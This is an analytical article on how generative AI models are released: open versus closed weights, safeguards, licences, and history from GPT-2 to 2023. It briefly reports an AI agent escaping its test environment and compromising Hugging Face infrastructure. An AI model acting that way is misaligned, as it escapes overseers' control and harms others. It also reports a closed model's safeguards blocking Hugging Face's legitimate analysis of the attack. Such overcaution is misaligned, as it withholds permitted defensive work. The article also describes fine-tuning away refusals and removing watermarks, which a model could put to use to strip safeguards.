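# Release speed and safety restriction in generative AI, and the dispute over open and closed models

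## What releasing a model means and what is traded off

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material after learning patterns from many examples. A company or research group that finishes such a model must decide how soon to let other people use it and how much control to keep once they do. Developers have argued about this in public since 2019, when the American company OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. The stakes have grown as models have improved, because the skills in biology and programming that make the best ones valuable can also help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Some developers let anyone download models nearly as capable as the best ones, while others keep theirs on their own servers.

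### Weights and safeguards

A model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output is good, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying one costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a 1.56-terabyte download that fits on a single hard drive (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone who has the file and powerful enough computers can run the model without asking its maker.

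People who have a model's weights can also alter it by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a small set of data. A clinic might fine-tune a model to make it better at medical notes, and someone else might do it to stop the model refusing dangerous requests. *Distillation* trains one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. It needs only those outputs, so it works even when the weights are private.

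Most people use a model without handling its weights, either through an app or website or by writing software that uses an *API*, an interface through which programs send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. The developer of a *closed model*, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only in these ways. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight model*. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether it is closed or open-weight.

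*Safeguards* are measures against misuse. Refusals learned in training are stored in the model's weights. Filters on requests and answers, limits on how much one customer can ask, monitoring and account bans are applied on the server that runs the model. Someone who downloads the weights avoids the server's safeguards and can then fine-tune the refusals away. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can also weaken refusals by accident. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

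### When to release, and how much control to keep

Developers decide when to release a model and how much control to keep afterwards separately, often weeks or months apart. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only through its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Interconnected, *Kimi's tightrope*, 2026). K3 was in effect a closed model for those eleven days. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September without saying whether it would ever publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

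Two compromises are common, one affecting mainly the release date and the other affecting control. In a *staged release*, the developer releases a model in steps, by size, audience or date, and reviews what has happened between steps. *Trusted access* gives vetted users a model, or functions of it, that the public does not get. Both can give defenders more time, for instance to repair software before attackers find the same flaws. The *preparation window* is the time between defenders getting a new ability and that ability becoming available without safeguards. A single company cannot make the window as long as it likes, because competitors catch up. The *open–closed lag* sets a rough limit: it is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, and estimates from 2026 put this lag at months.

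How quickly to release a model and how openly to release it are separate decisions, though public argument tends to pair "fast" with "open" and "safe" with "closed". A company can rush a closed model to millions of customers after a few days of testing. Z.ai, an open-weight developer, delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the risk of cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts that temporary restraint with the lasting approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

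The two decisions do affect each other, though. A developer that rushes a closed model can repair it on the server the next day. With open weights, nearly all the protection has to be in place before release, so Tse and colleagues argue that developers should lower the threshold at which test results trigger extra caution. Even careful testing has limits. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

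### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts model releases into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (the public uses the model through an app or website), cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. More open levels make a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but make its risks harder for the developer to control. Staged release fits awkwardly on this scale because it is a schedule that can end at any level. The newer list from Bengio and colleagues leaves it out and separates plain API access from an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model.

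Vetting can apply at several levels, but Solaiman points out that it works much better when the model stays on the developer's servers than when people download it, because approved recipients can pass the file on. The table below combines these accounts with Zhang's list of what developers can still do before their weights become public.

| Release option | Monitor use? | Patch safeguards? | Ban users? | Withdraw the model? |
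|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted partners, on the developer's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public app or website | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public API | Yes, with a narrow view of what customers build | Yes | Yes, though some return under new accounts | Yes |
| Weights sent to vetted recipients | No | Only by issuing a new version | Can refuse new copies only | No |
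| Weights anyone can download | No | Only by issuing a new version, which users may ignore | No | No |
| Full open source (weights, code and data information) | No | Same as above | No | No |

A developer loses most of its control over a model when it goes from offering an API to letting people download the weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a dangerous model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but it doesn't remove copies already on private machines. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. A developer in doubt therefore has a reason to wait. That reason is weaker if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model. Closed weights could also be stolen, and the thief could run them without any safeguards.

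The "No" entries for downloadable weights apply to the developer, but companies that host the model may still have some control. Analysts cited in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* (2026) expect few customers to run a model as large as Kimi K3 on their own hardware. The rest rent it from hosting companies, and Willison counted seven providers selling K3 through one marketplace, OpenRouter, on the day the weights came out. A host can check identities, limit usage and monitor requests, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists all three among the available controls. But a user whom one host turns away can try another, and size is a weaker barrier to running a model without a host than it seems. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises an 816-billion-parameter model that runs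 on two desktop computers.

### Open weights, open source and licences

News reports often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, requires much more. Under version 1.0 of its definition for AI, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make this practical, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot share, provided it describes that data fully.

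Few well-known models pass. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required information about data. Fully open models come mostly from research groups, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM among them. With only a model's weights, a researcher can test how it behaves but cannot trace a bias to the documents it learned from. James Landay, who directs Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, calls releasing only the weights "open distribution" in *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (Stanford HAI, 2026).

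Licences add a further layer. Under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, anyone may use, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek's models carry the first and OpenAI's gpt-oss the second. Other developers write their own terms:

- **Revenue thresholds.** A company that sells access to Kimi K3 as a service, and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Interconnected calls that figure "comically low", because almost every cloud platform exceeds it.
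- **Security reviews.** GLM-5.3 has a similar clause for hosting businesses above $10 billion. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, reproduce the text, which obliges such a business to pass a security review whose scope Z.ai decides.
- **Use restrictions.** Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* (2024) makes an acceptable-use policy part of the contract. MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, prohibits certain uses and also has a revenue threshold.
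- **Branding.** Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, required very large products to display its name. Lambert says that such rules have mostly not stuck.

In early September, Brand and Lambert saw Western developers, including Google and Meta, moving to permissive licences while the leading Chinese developers adopted stricter ones. In October, however, Meta released Muse Spark Open under a custom licence with commercial limits.

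These contracts offer weak protection against misuse. Solaiman notes that a developer cannot fully monitor what people do with downloaded weights, which makes breaches hard to find. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and courts have not tested many of the newer terms. A clause aimed at big hosting companies is more likely to work because they are easy to identify and have a lot to lose. GLM-5.3's security review may be an early attempt to put a safety check where someone can enforce it, but its threshold is so high that it would apply only to the largest hosting companies.

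### What restriction costs and what openness costs

While a release is delayed, people go without whatever good the model would have done. They lose more when the restriction is lasting, and some of them are people whom closed developers have little commercial reason to serve. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Running a model locally also protects privacy, because a hospital or law firm doesn't have to send its records to another company. Open models also compete on price. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* (2026) cites a study in which closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average.

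Withholding weights also limits outside scrutiny. Some research into how models work internally, and some work on making them behave as intended, requires the weights, so without them outsiders have to take more of a developer's safety claims on trust. Restriction can also hinder defence. In 2026 an AI agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to the American Action Forum, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so it completed the analysis with an open-weight model from Z.ai.

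Another argument for open models concerns power. If a few firms hold the best models, they decide who gets access, at what price, and whose values the models reflect. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in a 6,500-word essay that Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) summarises. Meta has not applied it to everything it builds. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that the company is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Governments can also cut off access to closed models. The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline under an export-control order. This shows that closed models can be withdrawn, and how exposed their customers are when that happens.

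However, a hurried release of any kind exposes the public to failures that more testing might have caught. Open weights make such failures harder to contain. The developer cannot see abuse or trace it to anyone, and one skilled person can remove the model's refusals and share the altered version with thousands of people who lack the skill. Tse and colleagues add that users can remove the hidden watermarks that identify text or images as machine-made. Ordinary flaws spread too, because many products may be built on one base model and nobody can make all their developers install a fix.

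Two points in the same framework narrow the case against openness. Running and fine-tuning the largest models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the authors expect misuse of frontier open weights to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They also leave out the danger of AI systems escaping human control because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

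Much of the disagreement is about how many of the benefits depend on having the weights. Working offline and some research on a model's internals require them, but cheap general access may not. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Seger and colleagues, rejects the choice between open and closed as a false dichotomy. As summarised in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it recommends against unrestricted release of the most capable models, with staged and gated access preserving many of the aims of open release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety and context. Both proposals still require somebody to decide who gets access, which is a weakness for anyone worried about concentrated power.

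The danger of a release also depends on the baseline used to judge it. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools, so a model that only matches one already public may add very little. Bengio and colleagues accept this reasoning but warn that a long series of releases, each acceptable compared with the one before, can raise the total risk a great deal.

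## 2019 to 2021: staged release and access through an API

### GPT-2's four releases

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening sentence, it could produce several paragraphs that often read as if a person had written them. The company announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but published only a much smaller version, along with a technical paper and code for generating text. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts.

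OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected other groups to reproduce the model, but thought that withholding it would limit how many could do so at first and give researchers time to discuss how to handle such systems. By May the company had settled on a staged release. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at OpenAI, describe it in full in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The sizes below are the number of parameters, or individual weights, in each model.

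| Month in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A template contract for sharing models with research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A better detector of GPT-2's text |

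Four research institutions studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public could download them. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* article and asked people whether the result was credible. When they hand-picked the best samples, people found text from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to that for real articles. In a second study without hand-picking, credibility scores out of ten were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Many participants noticed mistakes and explained them away.

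OpenAI cited the small final increase, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to release the full model. This marginal-risk argument depended on the baseline, because the gain over the version OpenAI had released in May was more than four times as large.

The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and each model produced consistent propaganda. Fine-tuning also helped the text evade an existing detector. But the detector almost never mislabelled human writing, so even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from an account could justify suspicion. The universities of Oregon and Texas studied the model's biases and the statistical detection of its output. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

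OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. People there talked about using the model for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw nobody writing code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that there was minimal evidence of misuse. They acknowledged that their method, which was suited to finding amateurs and moderately skilled programmers, could easily have missed a government or a sophisticated criminal group. They also knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

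### The case against withholding

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that academics in language processing reacted mostly with hostility. Many said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity. One of the critics, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, accepted in a post carried by Zeus News that convincing machine-written text posed some risk, having trained a network to fake product reviews in 2015. But he saw no point in OpenAI keeping its version private, because he expected one of the tens of equally strong laboratories to make the same advance within a month or two.

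Lipton was broadly right about what other laboratories could do. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a copy of the full-size model.

Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that restricting access is the only protection against something like a nuclear weapon, but that a tool for deception loses most of its power once the public knows about it. He wrote that Photoshop did little damage because everyone learned that photographs could be faked. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to produce. Zhang also judged GPT-2's samples too incoherent for anyone to misuse directly. He later added a correction because he had linked to the wrong samples, and the real ones were better.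 The Cornell results further weaken his point about incoherence, since readers often forgave the errors.

His complaint about research was stronger. Other scientists check a result by running the model and make progress by building on it, and withholding GPT-2 made both harder. In a tweet reprinted by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar, another machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and thwarting reproducibility. The Next Web quotes Matt Gardner complaining that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. OpenAI's later partnerships only partly met this objection, because each required a negotiated contract.

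### A copy for about $50,000

In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, explains that they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They rebuilt the training data using the method OpenAI had described, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google donated the computing, which was worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most datasets the copy predicted text about as well as the original.

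The students argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to reproduce, which it was not. They also saw release as a defence, because Grover's developers had found that a model that generates fake text is good at detecting it. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that publishing models helps people build detectors, but answered that it also enables misuse and that any detector can be evaded.

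The two sides disagreed less about secrecy. OpenAI had described its method and released smaller versions, so Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated groups could replicate the full model. Withholding the full weights had delayed public access to a comparable model by about six months, and during that time it mainly held back people who lacked the skill, the money or a donor to replicate it.

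### Practising before models became dangerous

OpenAI's defenders replied that if researchers were one day going to build a model they should not publish immediately, they needed to get used to delay and review beforehand, whether or not GPT-2 itself was dangerous. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, said that part of the aim was to discuss how to assess such risks and who should do it.

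This argument persuaded Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich who had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter model and announced that he would publish it. After talking to OpenAI staff and other researchers, he decided not to. He still doubted that GPT-2 was much of a threat, but wanted accepted safety norms in place before somebody built a more dangerous model. His model turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's, but Leahy (2019) wrote in *Addendum* that releasing it would still have undermined his message.

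Some companies and laboratories followed OpenAI's example. Grover's developers held back their largest versions for a time, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a smaller version of its text generator. But these choices were voluntary, and a single capable group that disagreed could put a full-size model online. Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI went ahead with its release that month, partly to complete its demonstration of staged release.

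### GPT-3 and structured access

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, a far more capable successor to GPT-2, only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: selling access would help pay for its research, small businesses would benefit more from renting the largest models because those models were so expensive to run, and the company could respond to misuse by changing or ending access.

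Customers had to request access, and OpenAI reviewed each application they built on the model before it went live. Reviewers asked who would use the application, how the developer planned to prevent abuse and how open-ended it was. Open-endedness mattered because a tool that writes any amount of text on any subject is easier to misuse than one that answers questions about mathematics. OpenAI said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, deception or spam.

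OpenAI (2024) later reported that these controls had helped it and Microsoft detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It said this would have been impossible if it had published the weights.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, turned this practice into a general argument. A model is both information, stored in a file that people can copy, and a tool that people can use. Developers had mostly asked which information to share. Shevlane thought that question had no satisfactory answer for a technology with both good and bad uses, because people who know enough to use it for good also know enough to misuse it. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute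 online could use it without restriction.

GPT-2 had the same problem, in his view. The smaller versions were less dangerous only because they were worse at everything.

The alternative is to let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to recreate it. This requires two sets of controls. *Use controls* determine who may use the model and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop people from altering the model or building their own version, which would let them remove the use controls. Both work best when the model stays on the developer's servers. Shevlane lists ways to protect a model on a user's own computer, such as encrypting the weights, but calls this "an uphill struggle".

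He proposed restoring some of the benefits of open models through the same interface. A customer could ask the developer to fine-tune the model. A researcher could submit a program to analyse the model's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results.

Critics could object that structured access leaves power with the developer. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He added that publishing the weights lets each person use a model but gives them no say in how others use it, and that those who already have power may gain the most. For example, employees can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss. The reply is convincing only where such outside bodies exist, and OpenAI itself wrote the rules for GPT-3. Structured access also doesn't stop another group from training and publishing a similar model.

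### EleutherAI's case for release

In July 2020, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that began as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 openly. In 2021 it published GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. Both were far smaller than GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

EleutherAI gave safety as its first reason for releasing model weights. It argued that researchers need the weights to study a model's internals, and that some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size were safe enough to study openly, and it wanted the research done before more dangerous models arrived. But if it obtained a model of unprecedented size, it would keep the weights private, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

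EleutherAI's second reason was that secrecy had already failed. It believed OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 by publishing the paper, which showed that anyone with enough money could scale up a simple design. It also expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause over 99% of the harm, and thought the well-funded groups among them would build their own models whatever OpenAI did.

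Both percentages are guesses, and the argument depends heavily on the second. Solaiman and colleagues had expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skill and resources. Keeping models from such people achieves little if they do little harm, but it is worth more if many of them could do serious harm with a capable model, even though restriction does not stop a government. Neither group had data to settle this.

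EleutherAI also compared the alarm over language models to "security theatre". It argued that a company could put its model behind a paid API at almost no cost and claim to have made the world safer, while cheap human-run troll farms carried on as before.

Other critics were also suspicious of OpenAI's commercial motives. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) observed that OpenAI was now selling technology it had once withheld for fear of misuse. In September 2020 the company licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in it. VentureBeat described the licence as exclusive and a further limit on access. Meanwhile, tens of thousands of people had applied to OpenAI's academic programme, which was starting with very few researchers. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI later told the US Senate in a written statement that withholding GPT-3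 had stifled research into its abilities, limits and biases.

OpenAI listed the commercial motive first among its reasons for offering access through an API. That motive made the company's word weak evidence that the controls were necessary, though a restriction can be both profitable and protective. Openness can also serve commercial ends. In an October 2022 email reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed releasing an open model about as capable as GPT-3. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money.

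### What such weak models could show

GPT-2 was a poor test of whether restriction prevents harm, because there might have been just as little misuse if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019. The model's longer texts often drifted into nonsense, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that people could by then train a model of the same class for about $20. He also quotes Clark, who looked back on the decision and compared it to trading in financial markets, where being right about what will happen seldom means being right about when.

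Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that OpenAI came to describe its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution", based on a belief that very powerful AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led the company's policy research, denied that this belief played a part. He said the company had released the model step by step and shared what it learned, as it later claimed to do with its products. He worried that calling the caution excessive would shift the burden of proof onto anyone who wanted to delay a release.

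The documents from 2019 better support Brundage's side of this argument. OpenAI cited spam, fake news and uncertainty at the time, and didn't mention a sudden leap in its original announcement. But Brundage doesn't show that the caution prevented anything.

The staged release of GPT-2 showed that a developer could share a model with outside researchers under contract, publish it in steps and learn something between them. The studies produced findings about persuasion, propaganda and detection that OpenAI did not have in February 2019. None of those findings stopped a release, even when Middlebury showed that extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI also lost no sales by waiting, because it had no commercial product until 2020. Developers faced a harder choice once they had paying customers and models with more dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview in 2026.

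## 2022 to mid-2023: fast launches, leaked weights and calls to pause

### Two ways to release an image generator

In 2022 the public could for the first time compare a closed model with an open-weight one of similar quality. Both generated images from text. OpenAI began giving a small group of trusted users access to the closed one, DALL-E 2, in April. By 18 May they had made more than three million images, and OpenAI announced in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that it would admit up to 1,000 more people a week from a waiting list. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and adjusted its filters as it watched what people tried. The resulting restrictions, described in OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, included rejecting uploaded photographs with realistic faces and blocking attempts to depict celebrities and politicians.

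The open-weight model was Stable Diffusion, which the startup Stability AI developed with the company Runway and academics in Munich. According to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), it went first to just over a thousand researchers and lacked DALL-E 2's filters against images of public figures. On 22 August Stability AI released the weights to the public. Willison (2022) wrote a week later that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a good enough graphics card could run the model at home. The licence prohibited illegal uses and false information, among other things. The official code included a filter for explicit images, but users could delete it.

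The weights leaked while access was still limited to researchers. TechCrunch reported that they had appeared on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where users were soon posting fake nudes of celebrities.

OpenAI removed DALL-E 2's waiting list on 28 September 2022, five weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release. It said that safety improvements made during the preview had made this possible. Competition may have mattered too, since a waiting list protects the public less once a similar tool is free to download.

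### Sexual abuse imagery

The best-documented harm linked to open models is sexual imagery of children and non-consenting adults. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) calls the arrival of open image models in 2021 and 2022 a "significant step-change". *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a study for the Stanford Internet Observatory and a child-safety charity, found that by June 2023 offenders were already using Stable Diffusion to make abuse images.

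That charity measured how common the images were in a sample of online communities dedicated to child abuse. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) reports that photorealistic AI images made up less than 1% of the abuse files there in 2023 and about 1% in a later update. In the update, about 83% of the AI-made images looked like photographs, up from 66%. Offenders most often started from versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway published in October 2022.

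The training data were part of the problem. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) compared LAION-5B, the public collection of web images used to train the model, with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The search found more than 1,000 verified cases, according to *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). Even without these images, a model that has learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two. Thorn also doubts that more care by the original developers would have prevented most of the abuse, because offenders prefer versions that hobbyists have since trained further on pornography.

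A safer successor could not replace the model either. Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, but many users complained and kept the older version. Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face in 2024, nearly two years after its release, following private appeals from two campaigners. Hugging Face denied removing it, and Thorn thinks Runway probably did. GitHub and the model-sharing site Civitai still offered copies.

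The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of abuse in 2025, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443 in a year. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. The total grew by only 14%, according to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which implies that still images fell by about a third.

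Analysts suspect that some offenders switched to video as open-source video models became more available. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the count also depends on where analysts look. The number of still images they found then rose again, from 4,512 in all of 2025 to 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). AI-made material remains a small share of all the abuse imagery the hotline handles.

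These counts don't show which models offenders used. Offenders' conversations with one another are better evidence that openness matters. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that open models "remain the tool of choice" because they work offline and nobody moderates them. Monitoring does deter this group, since some dark-web forums ban members who try to make abuse images with cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, for fear that the company could identify them. Offenders also fine-tune open models to reproduce the likeness of particular children. One forum offered 202 custom models in December 2025, some trained on images of known victims.

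Monitoring achieves little if the company tolerates what it sees. From late December 2025, users of Grok, a closed chatbot built into the social network X, asked it to undress people in photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million and estimated that three million were sexualised and that 23,000 of those showed children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The estimate for children implies that the sample contained only about a hundred such images.

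The gap between these millions and the hotline's 8,029 doesn't show that closed models are worse. "Sexualised" covers pictures of people in bikinis, while the hotline counts only images that its analysts have judged to be criminal. The two cases can be compared on how quickly the owner could act. X restricted the feature on 14 January, about two weeks after the flood of images began, although the separate Grok app reportedly continued to produce images of people undressed. Nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on private computers.

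Other alarming numbers are harder to tie to either kind of release. British children made 420 reports of suspected fake sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, but CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some may involve ordinary photo editing. AI-linked reports to the main US tip line rose from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025. Many of those reports don't establish that AI was involved, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

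### Galactica, ChatGPT and the rush that followed

Text models reached the general public a few months after image models. On 15 November 2022 Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other texts. Meta presented it as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific articles. Users soon got it to write nonsense, including a history of bears in space, and it attributed invented papers to real scientists. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found that its answers were often wrong but "sounded right and authoritative".

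Meta took the demo down after three days. It left the weights online for researchers, so the withdrawal mostly affected casual users.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, free to anyone who opened an account. It too invented facts, but OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation and refuse some requests, and had not advertised it as a scientific authority. A million people signed up in five days. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January.

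Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it mostly in-house. Its managers told staff that a mistake would damage Google's reputation more than a startup's. After ChatGPT's release, Google changed course and announced a rival, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that Google employees who tested Bard before its launch had urged the company to wait, and that one had called it "a pathological liar".

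Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day after Google's announcement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." The chatbot could become hostile in long conversations. It insulted people who corrected it, and it told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each.

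These failures were embarrassing more than dangerous, but both companies had launched products with faults that ordinary users found within days.

### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI defended frequent releases as a safety policy, which it called *iterative deployment*. Sam Altman made the case in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that people, governments and institutions need time to adapt to AI, and that they do so by using a series of gradually stronger systems. A company that worked in secret and then released something very powerful would give them no chance to prepare. Developers also learn from each release, because laboratory tests can't anticipate everything that millions of people will try.

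OpenAI had evidence for the second claim. It had worried that people would use GPT-3 for political disinformation, but it caught customers promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies, abuses it had either not foreseen or not expected to be so common. Microsoft likewise said it had not fully envisaged people chatting with its Bing search engine for hours. OpenAI still used the approach for its Sora 2 video generator, which it opened first by limited invitation and with restrictions on uploads of realistic people, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*.

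Critics objected that a launch also shows competitors what is possible and what customers want, so each launch shortens the time society has to adapt. OpenAI asked forecasters about this before it released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, in March 2023. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would reduce the pressure on rivals to speed up. OpenAI, which had already spent eight months on safety work, released GPT-4 without the extra delay and published the prediction alongside it.

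Anthropic finished training a first version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but held it back until after ChatGPT was out, partly to avoid speeding up the competition. This didn't prevent a race, because OpenAI started one by releasing ChatGPT. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, praised Anthropic's choice and contrasted it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to cause. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

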